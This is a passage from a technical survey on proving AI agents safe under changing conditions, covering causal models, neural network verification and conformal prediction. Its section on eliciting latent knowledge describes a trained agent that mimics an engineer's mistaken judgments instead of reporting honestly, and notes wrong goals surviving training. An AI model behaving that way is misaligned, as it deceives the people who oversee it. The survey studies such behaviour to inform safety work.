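Bellot and colleagues let the observer make generous assumptions. The agent is assumed to behave as if it had a causal model and to choose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. The model is also assumed to be *grounded*, meaning that for every action it gives the true probability of every outcome in the training environment. They use the model to describe the agent's behaviour and make no claim about how the agent works inside.

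In their main example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that blood pressure also influences. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a target level. The AI must now treat patients who take a second drug, which brings everybody's blood pressure to the target. Two causal models, here called A and B, fit the training data equally well:

| Share of patients for whom it works | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
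|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under model A | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with model B would choose treatment 0. The models' predictions differ for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure was off target in training, because the data don't include these patients' responses when it is on target. Under model A, treatment 1 would work for two-thirds of them in that case and treatment 0 for none. Under model B, treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none.

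The observer can rule out an action only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some other action. Let Y = 1 mean that the treatment works, let z be the blood pressure that the drug imposes, and let the subscript give the treatment. If the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(Y = 1, Z = z) > P₀(Y = 1, Z = z) + P₀(Z ≠ z).

The left side assumes that treatment 1 fails for every patient whose response is unknown, and the right side assumes that treatment 0 works for all of them. In the example, 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6, so treatment 0 remains possible. Suppose instead that 90% of the training patients had been on target, with the same success rates among them (100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0). Then 0.9 would be greater than 0.45 + 0.1, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. If treatment 0 were the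 dangerous one, this would be a safety guarantee.

Prediction works best when the new conditions were already common in training. When no pair of actions meets the condition, there are always two models that fit the data but recommend different actions. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities. But if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule anything out, no matter how long the record is.

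The predictions are weaker still if the AI has the wrong goal. If it pursues its own notion of health and the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to the recorded outcome, the observer again can't rule out any action. Bellot and colleagues recover some information by assuming that the AI's notion and the recorded outcome usually agree, but CoinRun shows that even perfect agreement in training can end after a shift.

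### Asking the agent what it knows

An agent with an accurate causal model may know that an action is dangerous when no human can tell, so an owner who cannot predict the agent's behavior could try asking it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee this.

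An agent here is a map from each shift to a policy, as in Richens and Everitt's work. It is *robustly capable* if the policy it assigns to each shift is optimal under that shift, and robustly capable on the training conditions if this holds for each of those conditions. An answer is honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable.

One of their examples is an AI that labels code as correct or faulty while a human engineer marks its answers. If every mark in training is right, an agent that reports whether the code is correct gives the same answers during training as an *evaluation simulator*, which predicts what the engineer would say. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the evaluation simulator calls correct.

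The proof is short:

1. Take an agent that is optimal everywhere for the goal of matching the evaluator.
2. In training the evaluator is always right, so this agent's policies are also optimal for the goal of giving the most probable answer.
3. A training method that may output any agent that is robustly capable on the training conditions may therefore output this one.
4. Under a shift where the evaluator makes mistakes, the agent repeats them.

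The same argument applies to any two goals that produce the same behavior in training but very different behavior afterwards, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

Predictable mistakes by the engineer during training make the problem worse. Suppose the engineer reviews 100 pieces of code and approves all ten that contain a certain fault, which the AI can recognise. An honest agent scores 90 and an evaluation simulator scores 100, so every robustly capable agent is a simulator. If the developers remove those ten pieces, dishonesty no longer raises the score, but both agents now score 90 out of 90 and the developers cannot tell them apart.

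A critic could reject the assumption that training is indifferent between all agents that do equally well in it. Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what the developers know, so their theorem would not apply if developers had a reliable theory of which goals training favours. The regularities in Brown and Young's mazes, and the larger models that resisted the option-A shortcut, suggest that training does favour some goals over others, but neither experiment shows that it favours honesty.

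The demand for certainty can also be challenged. The theorem does not rule out a method that produces an honest agent 999 times in 1,000, and such a method could still support a probability bound if somebody could establish that rate. The theorem also covers only feedback on what an agent does. It does not cover methods that examine the inner workings of a network, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to give feedback.

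Another assumption is that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without it, the problem is harder, because a question might refer to something missing from the agent's model.

### What a causal model contributes to a safety rule

Causal models are still useful for safety because they let an agent's owner state rules that can't be written in terms of recorded outcomes alone. On one common account, for example, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent decided otherwise. To apply that definition, the owner needs a model of what would have happened under a different decision.

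In the medical example, treatment 1 works for more of the training patients than treatment 0. But under both models, 20% of patients would recover with treatment 0 and not with treatment 1. The success rates alone are compatible with any figure from 0% (if treatment 1 works for everyone treatment 0 helps) to 40% (if the treatments help entirely different people). With a causal model, the owner could forbid any treatment that leaves more than 5% of patients worse off than treatment 0 would, and could calculate that treatment 1 breaks this rule. The owner has to choose the 5% limit, because the model does not supply it.

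In slides on their paper, Bellot and colleagues propose defining safety specifications such as harm and fairness on the agent's own causal model. But the owner can't infer that model from the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove, for instance, that whatever an agent does, its model could represent its decisions as fair. A model that people can inspect, such as the separate world model in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, avoids this problem, though it may be wrong about the world.

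A separate safety rule also makes regret bounds more useful. If the owner defines a second utility that is 1 when no harm occurs and 0 otherwise, a regret of δ on this utility means the probability of harm is at most δ above the lowest achievable. Where the theorem of Richens and Everitt applies, a sufficiently accurate causal model yields policies with low regret on this utility too, provided the agent knows what has changed. A van that maximised only the second utility might never leave the depot, so the owner would use that utility as a limit and choose the most useful policy that satisfies it.

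## What can be proved about one fixed policy when its environment changes?

In *worst-case verification*, engineers can prove that a fixed policy obeys a safety rule under every condition in a set they specify beforehand. They don't need to estimate how likely each condition is. The proof covers any shift within the set, even one nobody has observed, but not a shift outside it, however small that shift is.

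Suppose a delivery van drives along a straight road in a crosswind. Let x be its distance from the centre of the lane, with the edges of the lane at −1 and 1. At each step the policy steers back by a fifth of that distance, u = −0.2x, and the wind pushes the van sideways by w. The next position is

x′ = x + u + w = 0.8x + w.

The safety rule is that x must stay between −1 and 1. The set of conditions contains every sequence of gusts in which no gust exceeds 0.2 in either direction.

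If x is between −1 and 1, then 0.8x is between −0.8 and 0.8, and a gust of at most 0.2 leaves x′ between −1 and 1. The same argument applies to every later step, so the van never leaves its lane. This holds whether the gusts alternate, always come from one side, or depend on where the van is.

With gusts of up to 0.3, the proof fails because a van at the edge of the lane can reach 1.1. A failed proof doesn't always mean that a policy is unsafe, but this policy can let a van leave the lane. Five gusts of 0.3 in a row take a van from the centre to 0.30, 0.54, 0.73, 0.89 and then 1.01, which is past the edge.

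### Sets that the van cannot leave

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If no gust exceeds W, the stretch from −c to c is invariant when 0.8c + W ≤ c, or equivalently c ≥ 5W. With gusts of up to 0.1, a van that starts within 0.5 of the centre stays within 0.5. With gusts of up to 0.3, the smallest invariant stretch runs from −1.5 to 1.5 and includes unsafe positions.

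Invariant sets are harder to find when the state has many variables. Engineers therefore often look for a *barrier certificate*, a function B that is positive at unsafe states and that the system can never push from zero or below to above zero. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x′) ≤ 0 for every permitted disturbance.

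For a van that starts in its lane, B(x) = x² − 1 meets all three conditions with gusts of up to 0.2. With gusts of up to 0.3, condition 3 fails because B can rise from 0 at x = 1 to 0.21 at x = 1.1. For systems that move continuously instead of in steps, *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) states condition 3 differently, requiring B to be falling wherever it equals zero. Only condition 3 depends on the policy, so only that condition needs rechecking if the policy changes.

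Every safe system has a barrier certificate, according to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), but a practical search can miss it because the search covers only functions of some chosen form. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) notes that failing to find a polynomial certificate therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. For example, no straight line B(x) = ax + b works for the van, since it would have to be positive beyond both edges of the lane but not in the middle.

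### Bounding what a network can do

A trained policy is usually a network with thousands of weights, not a formula like u = −0.2x. To verify it, we need to know what outputs it can produce over a range of inputs. *Interval bound propagation* bounds these outputs layer by layer, using the lowest and highest possible values in one layer to calculate the lowest and highest in the next.

Here is a small network that computes the van's policy. The function relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

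h₁ = relu(1 + x)
h₂ = relu(1 − x)
u = −0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂

When x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 2. The bounds on u are therefore −0.2 and 0.2, which are exact.

Now put a second layer before the output:

g₁ = relu(1.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ − 1)
g₂ = relu(0.5h₁ + 1.5h₂ − 1)

Since h₁ + h₂ is always 2, g₁ equals h₁ and g₂ equals h₂, and the network steers exactly as before. But interval bound propagation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could both be 2 at once, which would require the van to be at both edges of the lane. The upper bound on g₁ becomes 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 3. Each further copy of this layer repeats the mistake, starting from a range that is already too wide:

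| Hidden layers | True range of steering | Calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.2 | ±0.2 |
| 2 | ±0.2 | ±0.3 |
| 3 | ±0.2 | ±0.5 |
| 4 | ±0.2 | ±0.9 |
| 10 | ±0.2 | ±51.3 |

The calculated bounds are still sound, since the true range always lies inside them, but with ten layers they are useless.

*Linear bound propagation* is tighter because it bounds each neuron by a linear function of the input instead of by two numbers. In this network it would keep h₁ as 1 + x and h₂ as 1 − x, so the errors would cancel and the bounds would be exact at any depth. It loses precision when the input z to a relu may be positive or negative. If z is between −1 and 1, for example, the best straight line above relu(z) is 0.5z + 0.5, which is 0.5 too high at z = 0.

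*Branch and bound* removes this error by treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases, since relu is exactly linear in each. This takes more time because each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce a billion.

An annual competition shows how much splitting helps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. The tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about whether a network obeys a given rule. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting, settled 92, with 54 proofs and 38 counterexamples. Three tools that split cases settled all 186. When researchers first posed these questions, some took days and some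 runs never finished.

### Closing the loop

Bounds on a network's output do not show that the van stays in its lane, because each steering command changes the position from which the network computes the next one. A *closed-loop* proof follows the policy and its environment together:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible initial state.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give in those states.
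3. Use a model of the environment to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, and repeat.

Step 3 fails even for the van if it simply adds the ranges of x, u and w. If x is within ±1 and u and w are each within ±0.2, the sum puts the next position within ±1.4. That sum includes the case where a van at the right-hand edge steers further right, which the policy never does.

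One remedy is to divide the lane into pieces of width d and treat each separately. In the outermost piece the van steers back by at least 0.2(1 − d), so the proof succeeds for gusts of up to that size. Four pieces are enough for gusts of 0.1, 20 pieces for 0.18 and 200 pieces for 0.198. But 200 pieces along each of twelve variables would make about 4 × 10²⁷ boxes. Keeping track of how u depends on x takes far less computation. Substituting u = −0.2x before calculating any range gives 0.8x + w, and the proof then covers gusts of up to 0.2 without dividing the lane.

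Verification tools combine both remedies. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools. One of them, CROWN-Reach, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the system's motion, and splits the set of starting states where necessary.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

Gusts of wind can be modeled as disturbances of limited size, but sometimes the uncertain part of the environment is a probability. A *Markov decision process* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of these probability distributions with an *uncertainty set* of possible distributions, and a policy is evaluated under the worst of them.

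Suppose the van is in the centre of its lane, at the edge, or off the road. From the centre, it drifts to the edge with a probability between 10% and 20% at each step. From the edge, it leaves the road with a probability between 5% and 10%, and otherwise returns to the centre. Let V_k(s) be the lowest possible probability that a van in state s is still on the road after k more steps. Then

V_{k+1}(s) = min over P in U(s) of Σ_{s′} P(s′) × V_k(s′),

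where U(s) is the uncertainty set for state s under the van's policy. V₀ is 1 on the road, and V is always 0 off it.

| Steps left | From the centre | From the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 88.2% |

The entry for two steps from the centre is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. To find the best policy as well, an algorithm would take the maximum over actions at each step. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as the ordinary recursion with an extra minimisation inside it. That minimisation can be slow to compute. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that the recursion converges steadily, but a single update can take too much computation to be practical.

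The recursion also assumes that the worst cases in different states are independent of each other, a property called *rectangularity*. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that without it, finding the worst case is NP-hard in general, even for convex sets. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément and Si, 2024) proves that this kind of recursion works in full generality only for rectangular sets.

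Assuming independence makes the set larger than it needs to be. Suppose that on any given day either the drift from the centre or the risk at the edge is at its worst, but never both. The lowest probability of staying on the road for three steps is then 98.1%. The rectangular set gives 96.4%, which is still a sound lower bound but nearly doubles the apparent risk.

*Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) reports the same effect in an experiment. At one level of uncertainty, a single policy had a worst-case value of 35.6 over a set that linked the states and 31.5 over a rectangular one. Optimising the policy for the rectangular set raised the second figure to 38.7. But that set includes impossible combinations of conditions, and guarding against them may make a policy perform worse in conditions that could occur.

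### How large a system can tools verify?

The 2026 neural network verification competition had 24 benchmarks in its main track, up from the 16 that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

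The networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million, but the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard they are to verify. Some questions about the largest network, an image classifier, involve changes to only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 questions on a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers, chosen partly because they had been hard for it to verify. The vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team proposed for another benchmark use the architecture behind most language models but have just two or three layers, because deeper ones are hard to verify.

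In one benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network of about 4,000 weights sorts those lists into two classes. The tools verify only the second network. A proof covers every point in a box around a sentence's variants, but it does not guarantee that the language model would put a new paraphrase inside that box.

Closed-loop proofs are harder, and the controllers are smaller. In the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, no controller has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no system has more than twelve state variables. The last column gives the times of the tools that succeeded:

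| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Driving or flying time covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | 6 | about 100 | 5 s | 0.1–3 s |
| Steer a simple car to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 7–11 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s–58 min |
| Avoid an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2–7 min |
| Avoid an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2–33 s |
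| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | no proof |

Some of the proofs succeeded because they covered only a small set of starting states. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the full set, but it succeeded when each of six variables was limited to a hundredth of its original range. The docking spacecraft looked stable in simulations, but the sets of states calculated by another tool, CORA, grew too large to prove anything. For the robot that avoids an obstacle, training the controller on whole sets of states instead of single points made it far quicker to verify, so developers can make a proof easier before they attempt it.

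All of these closed-loop results cover only seconds of operation, whereas the van's invariant set covers any length of time. Some tools can also check certificates that cover unlimited time. In the network competition, three tools settled all twelve questions about learned safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. These questions cover the whole bounded state space rather than a small region around one example.

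A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produces it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Wrong proofs are hard to spot when nobody knows the true answer, so the competition includes some problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. The organisers want each tool to eventually supply a proof whenever it claims that a property holds.

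### Who decides what belongs in the set?

A verifier takes the set of conditions as given, and the people who choose that set may have aims other than realism. In one benchmark on electricity grids, the designers varied the size of demand changes according to how easily a standard attack could find a failure, and they acknowledge that these changes do not exactly match physical laws. Another benchmark covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. Such sets are useful for comparing tools, but a proof over camera movements that small is little evidence about a camera on a moving van.

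Learning the set from data is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on what the generative model has learned. In a benchmark on handwritten digits, a generative network produces slanted versions of each image, and the tools check that a classifier labels all of them correctly. The proof covers the images that the network can produce from a chosen range of inputs. Whether those images include the slants found in real handwriting has to be tested separately.

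A different timing assumption can reverse a verification result. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools verified that a pendulum controller obeys a rule, assuming it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, modeled the controller as reacting continuously, and under that model the same controller breaks the rule.

Someone has to justify the van's limit of 0.2. If the strongest gust recorded over one winter was 0.15, the limit leaves a margin, but the recordings can't prove that no gust will exceed 0.2. Statistical methods can bound the chance of such a gust if future winters resemble the recorded one.

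Causal knowledge can help the owner notice what the set leaves out. If she treats shifts as interventions, as Richens and Everitt do, she has to consider changes to every mechanism, including the steering. On ice, steering might have only a fraction g of its usual effect, which gives

x′ = (1 − 0.2g)x + w.

The van now stays in its lane only if gusts are at most 0.2g, so g = 0.5 lowers the limit from 0.2 to 0.1. A set that describes only the wind doesn't represent this change correctly, however large the set is.

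It can also justify excluding a combination of conditions from the proof. If g may be anything from 0.5 to 1 and gusts may reach 0.2, the proof fails because it must cover ice and strong wind together. But if ice forms on this road only in nearly still air, when no gust exceeds 0.1, the owner can exclude that combination, and the proof succeeds for all the remaining cases.

Recordings in which ice and strong wind never coincide are not enough to justify this exclusion. They might come from a sheltered valley that freezes and a windy coast that has so far stayed warm, so one cold night on the coast could bring both. If wind prevents ice from forming, the exclusion is safer, but it still depends on the causal model including every source of ice, such as a burst main, whose water can freeze on a windy day.

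## What can sampled runs guarantee when the environment or the policy changes?

Sampled runs can support a bound on the probability of harm, but only for the policy that produced them and the conditions it ran in. If either changes, the owner has to bound how much the behaviour could have changed, or sample again.

The simplest bound comes from counting safe runs, as with the pond robot's 300 crossings. If a delivery van completes 1,000 independent trips without hurting anyone, its owner can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of trips are safe, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Unlike a worst-case proof, this bound doesn't need a limit on the wind, because the trips include gusts at their usual frequency. But it covers only trips from the same distribution, so 1,000 summer trips give no guarantee for icy roads.

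The same reasoning applies when some runs fail. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) states that after k failures in N runs, the probability of a safe run follows a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. One of the paper's simulated cars failed in two of 50 runs, so 96% of its runs were safe, but the 95% lower bound on its probability of a safe run is only about 88%.

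### Turning recorded errors into a safety margin

*Conformal prediction*, the method behind the tube around a pedestrian's predicted path, calculates how much distance a car should keep from a pedestrian. Counting can show how safe a finished policy is, but it can't provide this distance. The 99 recorded pedestrians are the method's *calibration set*, which the designers must keep separate from the prediction model's training data. Each pedestrian's *score* is her greatest distance from the predicted path at any moment of the walk, and the threshold r is the 95th smallest score. In general, for n recordings and a permitted error rate α, r is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If the car must stay at least a distance d from people, the planner keeps it at least d + r from the predicted position at every moment.

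A pedestrian who strays by no more than r is then always at least d from the car. There is at least a 95% chance that she strays by no more than r if her score and the other 99 are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable.

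The 95% guarantee holds however inaccurate the prediction model is, though an inaccurate model produces large scores, which make the car drive too cautiously. The number of recordings matters more, because with fewer than 19 the formula requires a score larger than any in the calibration set, so no finite margin guarantees 95%.

The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. About one in twenty sets of 99 recordings gives a tube that will contain fewer than 91% of future pedestrians. Designers who want confidence in their particular set must pick a higher score. With 1,000 recordings and a target of 90%, the ordinary rule uses the 901st smallest score. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a correction that raises this to the 939th, which gives 95% confidence that the tube will contain at least 90% of future pedestrians.

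### How much a shift can cost

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If the probability that a pedestrian stays inside the tube was at least 0.95 in the old conditions, and the distance to the new conditions is 0.03, that probability is still at least 0.92. A distance of 0.03 could arise if 3% of pedestrians took up electric scooters and the rest behaved as before.

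Designers who expect such a shift can keep the full 95% by aiming for 98% in the old conditions, which means taking the 98th smallest of 99 scores. If the distance is 0.05 or more, they would have to aim for 100%, which no finite margin guarantees.

The loss is worse for guarantees against rare harm. A shift of 0.03 lowers the van's bound from 99.7% to 96.7%, so up to 3.3% of trips could be harmful, instead of 0.3%.

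Total variation can also make a harmless shift look serious. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 cm, and every pedestrian starts to stray 10 cm further. The total variation distance is then about 0.08, and the bound falls to 87%, although adding 10 cm to the tube would restore the 95%. So it helps to know whether a few people now behave very differently or everyone behaves slightly differently.

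Statisticians have several versions of conformal prediction for shifted conditions, which differ in what the designers must know:

| Version | What the designers must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | That old and new runs are exchangeable | 95% for the next run |
| Weighted | How much more or less common each recorded case has become | 95% for the next run, if these ratios are right |
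| Robust | A limit on the size of the shift | 95% for the next run, after any shift within the limit |
| Adaptive | Whether each past prediction held | 95% on average over a long series |

If rainy days make up 20% of the recordings but 60% of the new conditions, the weighted version gives each rainy recording a weight of 3 and each dry recording a weight of 0.5. This works only if people still behave in rain as they did before. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* notes that designers usually have to estimate such ratios, and that coverage (the share of runs whose score is within the threshold) can fall as a result.

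The adaptive version widens the tube after a miss and narrows it after a success, and needs no advance knowledge of the shift. But it guarantees only an average success rate, which is a poor guarantee of safety. If one crossing in twenty is outside a school, a car could fail at every school crossing and still be right at 95% of crossings.

### Shifts from outside

The robust version needs a limit on the shift, and a large limit makes the car very cautious. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, first reduce the shift that the limit has to cover. They assume that the car can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that indicates how conditions have changed. They train a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to produce realistic prediction errors for each value of that quantity. On the road, the car measures the current value, generates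 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, and calculates a threshold from them, then adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. They trained the diffusion model on five of ten environments that differed in how far the obstacles drifted sideways. The car identified its environment from the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage.

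When the car planned its whole route at the start, a threshold from one fixed set of recordings led to frequent collisions, and synthetic scores without the margin led to some. Using synthetic scores with the margin, the car was almost perfectly safe and met the coverage target in all ten environments, including the five that were new to the diffusion model. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even where coverage was poor, so the car can sometimes be safe despite low coverage.

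The guarantee depends on the limit for the remaining difference, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without prior information. They estimate it from a few real runs or from the diffusion model's error on held-out data. For conditions with no data, they pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen. Pooling is reasonable for obstacles that drift slightly more or less, but it would fail if two different causes produced the same reading. For example, roads might be equally crowded during a festival and an evacuation, but pedestrians would behave very differently.

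### When the margin changes the behaviour it came from

The obstacles in that experiment caused an external shift, and Rahaman and colleagues leave obstacles that react to the car for future work. Real pedestrians do react, so a new margin causes a policy-induced shift that can invalidate the recordings used to set that margin.

This can turn a safe system into one that always fails. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* gives an example with a single state x, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1 and must never fall below 0. In the designers' model, a positive command u raises x, but in reality it lowers x.

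The old policy always uses u = −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The designers compare the model's predicted speed with the real speed and find that in 90% of runs the error never exceeds 1.34. They then build a controller that allows for errors up to that size, using the command u = 1.34 − 0.5x. This controller would be safe if the error stayed within 1.34, but its commands drive x down and every run ends in failure. The error grows with the size of the command, and the old policy used only small commands, so its recordings did not show how large the error could become.

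Tabbara and colleagues may have seen a milder case in their simulations of a car overtaking on a highway. A basic controller drove the car until a learned function predicted danger, and then a learned safety policy took over. They trained five versions of this function and policy, and used conformal prediction to correct each version so that it took over earlier if its function had tended to overestimate safety. The basic controller alone failed in 46% of runs. The version with the smallest correction failed in 2% of its 50 runs, and the version with the largest failed in 22%.

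Their explanation is that early takeovers put the safety policy in situations it had rarely met in training. Alternatively, the version with the largest correction may have had the worst function and policy to begin with. Either way, the corrected threshold did not guarantee a safe car. Their solution is to keep the combined policy fixed, run it afresh, and apply the beta rule to the number of failures.

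### Searching for a margin that reproduces itself

Counting afresh works for a policy that the owner has finished changing, but it doesn't supply the right margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* proposes recording runs under the new policy, recalculating the margin, updating the policy, and repeating these steps until the margin stops changing. The recordings then come from the policy that uses the margin, so the ordinary guarantee applies. Each round moves the margin only part of the way to its newly calculated value to avoid overshooting.

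The search is certain to converge if the cycle is a *contraction*, meaning that changing the margin by one metre changes the next calculated margin by less than a metre. If it changes by half a metre, for example, each full round halves the remaining distance to the final margin. The safety guarantee holds only once the search has converged, so it does not cover the policies used before then.

The experiments used simulated vehicles crossing a circle. With two vehicles, only one used a margin, and the permitted error rate was 15%. With three vehicles, all used margins, and the permitted error rate was 10%. "Retraining" in the table means the designers also retrained the prediction model in each round.

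| Vehicles and method | Collisions | Reached goal safely | Prediction errors beyond margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no margin | 43% | 57% | – |
| Two, one calibration | 0% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| Two, repeated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 12.4% |
| Two, repeated with retraining | 1.5% | 97% | 4.1% |
| Three, no margin | 35.2% | 24.5% | – |
| Three, one calibration | 2.3% | 88.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, repeated | 1% | 87.5% | 11.0% |
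| Three, repeated with retraining | 0% | 97% | 7.1% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and far too optimistic with three. So designers can't correct it by always adding a little to the first margin.

The rounds before convergence were sometimes dangerous. With two vehicles and no retraining, collisions rose from 0% in the first round to 6.5% in the second before falling to 0.5% in the fourth. With three vehicles and retraining, 71% of prediction errors exceeded the first margin. A vehicle on a real road would expose other people to these intermediate policies.

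With three vehicles and no retraining, the margins also began to drift again when the search continued past its stopping point. This would not happen if the search were a contraction, as the convergence theorem assumes, so that assumption probably fails in this case. Designers who stop the search as soon as the margins barely change could mistake a pause for convergence.

### Paying for each update in advance

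Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee that holds in every round. Before each update, they work out how much the new policy could worsen the scores and add that amount to the margin.

Let q be the threshold that the designers calculate from runs of the current policy. Suppose that if the car's commands change by at most some amount, no pedestrian's path moves by more than β times that amount. The threshold for the new policy is then at most

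q + β × (largest change in any command).

This is circular, because the new commands depend on the new margin. One way out is to search for the smallest margin that covers its own consequences. Another is to assume that the planner responds smoothly too, so that changing the margin by one metre moves people by at most κ metres. If the current margin is r, the next margin r′ must then satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

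For κ below 1, the smallest solution is (q + κr)/(1 + κ) when q is at most r, and (q − κr)/(1 − κ) when q is greater than r.

In one of their experiments, a simulated quadcopter flew among five others with a margin of 8 m and κ = 0.6. The first recordings gave a threshold of 1.31 m. Cutting the margin to 1.31 m at once would change the quadcopter's behaviour a lot, and the others might react. The rule instead gives a margin of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. Reducing the margin by 4.18 m can worsen the scores by at most 0.6 × 4.18 ≈ 2.51 m, and the new margin covers this because 1.31 + 2.51 = 3.82. By the fifth update, the margin was down to about 1 m and the quadcopter's reward for progress had risen from about 1.6 to 2.7.

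Each update guarantees, with 95% confidence over the recordings, that the next policy is safe in at least 90% of runs. The designers can choose both numbers. They also need a first margin that is already safe, which they can usually get by making it very large, and the planner has to find a route that respects each new margin.

Convergence is a separate matter. The theorem requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopters, although their margin did settle.

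In the other experiment, a simulated pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, and the designers deliberately used a prediction model that ignored this. They recorded 1,000 runs per round. With the offset, the margin shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When they recalibrated every round without the offset, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. Margins based only on the first recordings stayed at about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed.

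The quadcopter results are weaker evidence for the offset, because none of the methods caused a collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and hardly reacted to changes in policy.

The most doubtful assumption is that people react smoothly. A pedestrian might wait for a car at 31 km/h and step out in front of one at 30 km/h. No modest value of β covers a change that abrupt. The designers can estimate β from data, but the estimate will be too low if the data include no cars near the critical speed.

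### The same offset for errors in a model

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* applies this idea to a controller that chooses safe commands as it runs, using a barrier function of the kind behind barrier certificates. The controller relies on an imperfect model of its own motion. The score is the model's largest error during a run, and the margin is the error the controller allows for. The offset is an upper bound on how much a change of policy can increase the score for runs from the same starting point.

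If both the real system and the controller respond smoothly, the designers can calculate such an offset. The system then stays in its safe set throughout the run with the chosen probability, provided that a command satisfying the barrier condition always exists. Unlike the method for pedestrians, this one doesn't need a safe initial policy. But it suits short runs best, because the offset can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, if the effect of a small policy change can grow tenfold in five seconds, it can grow about a hundredfold in ten.

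The main test was a maze with 17 round obstacles, κ = 0.3 and a coverage target of 90%. The researchers ran 20 rounds, each with 200 runs for calibration and 500 for evaluation. The margin settled at about 2.38 within roughly two rounds. Coverage was 99.8% with the offset, 87.2% with recalibration but no offset, and 66.8% with a single calibration. The offset kept the statistical guarantee valid, but it prevented no collisions, since all three controllers avoided every obstacle in every run. The controller with the offset was probably more cautious than it needed to be, because its coverage was so far above the target.

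### How errors add up over many updates

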